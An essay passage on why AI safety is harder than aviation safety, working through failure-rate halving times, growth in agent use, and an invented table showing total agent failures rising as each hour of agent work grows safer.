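Barak gives two reasons why AI safety is harder than aviation safety. Developers have less time, since AI may go from the equivalent of bicycles to spaceships in a decade. They also have no single outcome to aim for, like a safe landing, because a general-purpose system can go wrong in as many ways as people can.

The second reason makes the first harder to deal with. GPT-6.2 performed about the same as its predecessor on some measures and worse on others, and whether it is safer overall depends on how much each measure matters. Airlines face less of this problem because nobody would accept more crashes in return for fewer delays. Driverless cars also have one overriding outcome, crashes, which is why Waymo's safety is much easier to judge than OpenAI's.

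A hundredfold improvement takes about 6.6 halvings of the failure rate, because 2 to the power of 6.6 is about 100. Assuming a constant halving time of nine years, as in aviation, this would take about 60 years. Barak's figure of 50 years is lower because he measures deaths per passenger-kilometre, which also fall when flights get longer. To achieve the same improvement in a decade, AI developers would have to halve their failure rate every 18 months.

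That might still not reduce the harm, because use is growing too. If the failure rate halves every *h* years and use doubles every *d* years, the total number of failures after *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = *F*₀ × 2^(*t*/*d* − *t*/*h*)

where *F*₀ is the number at the start. The total falls only if *h* is shorter than *d*. Airlines met this condition, because their passenger numbers doubled only about every 13 years between 1970 and 2019.

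AI might not meet it. In this invented example, failures per agent-hour halve every year, nine times as fast as in aviation, but the number of agent-hours doubles every six months:

| Year | Agent-hours | Failures per million agent-hours | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 4 million | 50 | 200 |
| 2 | 16 million | 25 | 400 |
| 3 | 64 million | 12.5 | 800 |

The total number of failures doubles every year. After 6.6 years, each hour of work is a hundred times safer, but agents do 10,000 times as much work, so they fail a hundred times as often.

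The example treats all failures as equally serious, which is probably too optimistic. As agents become more reliable, people are likely to give them more dangerous work, much as mine owners opened gassier seams once they had the Davy lamp. If the average harm from a failure also doubled every year, total harm would grow fourfold each year. To keep total harm level, developers would have to halve the failure rate every four months, or companies would have to deploy agents more slowly.
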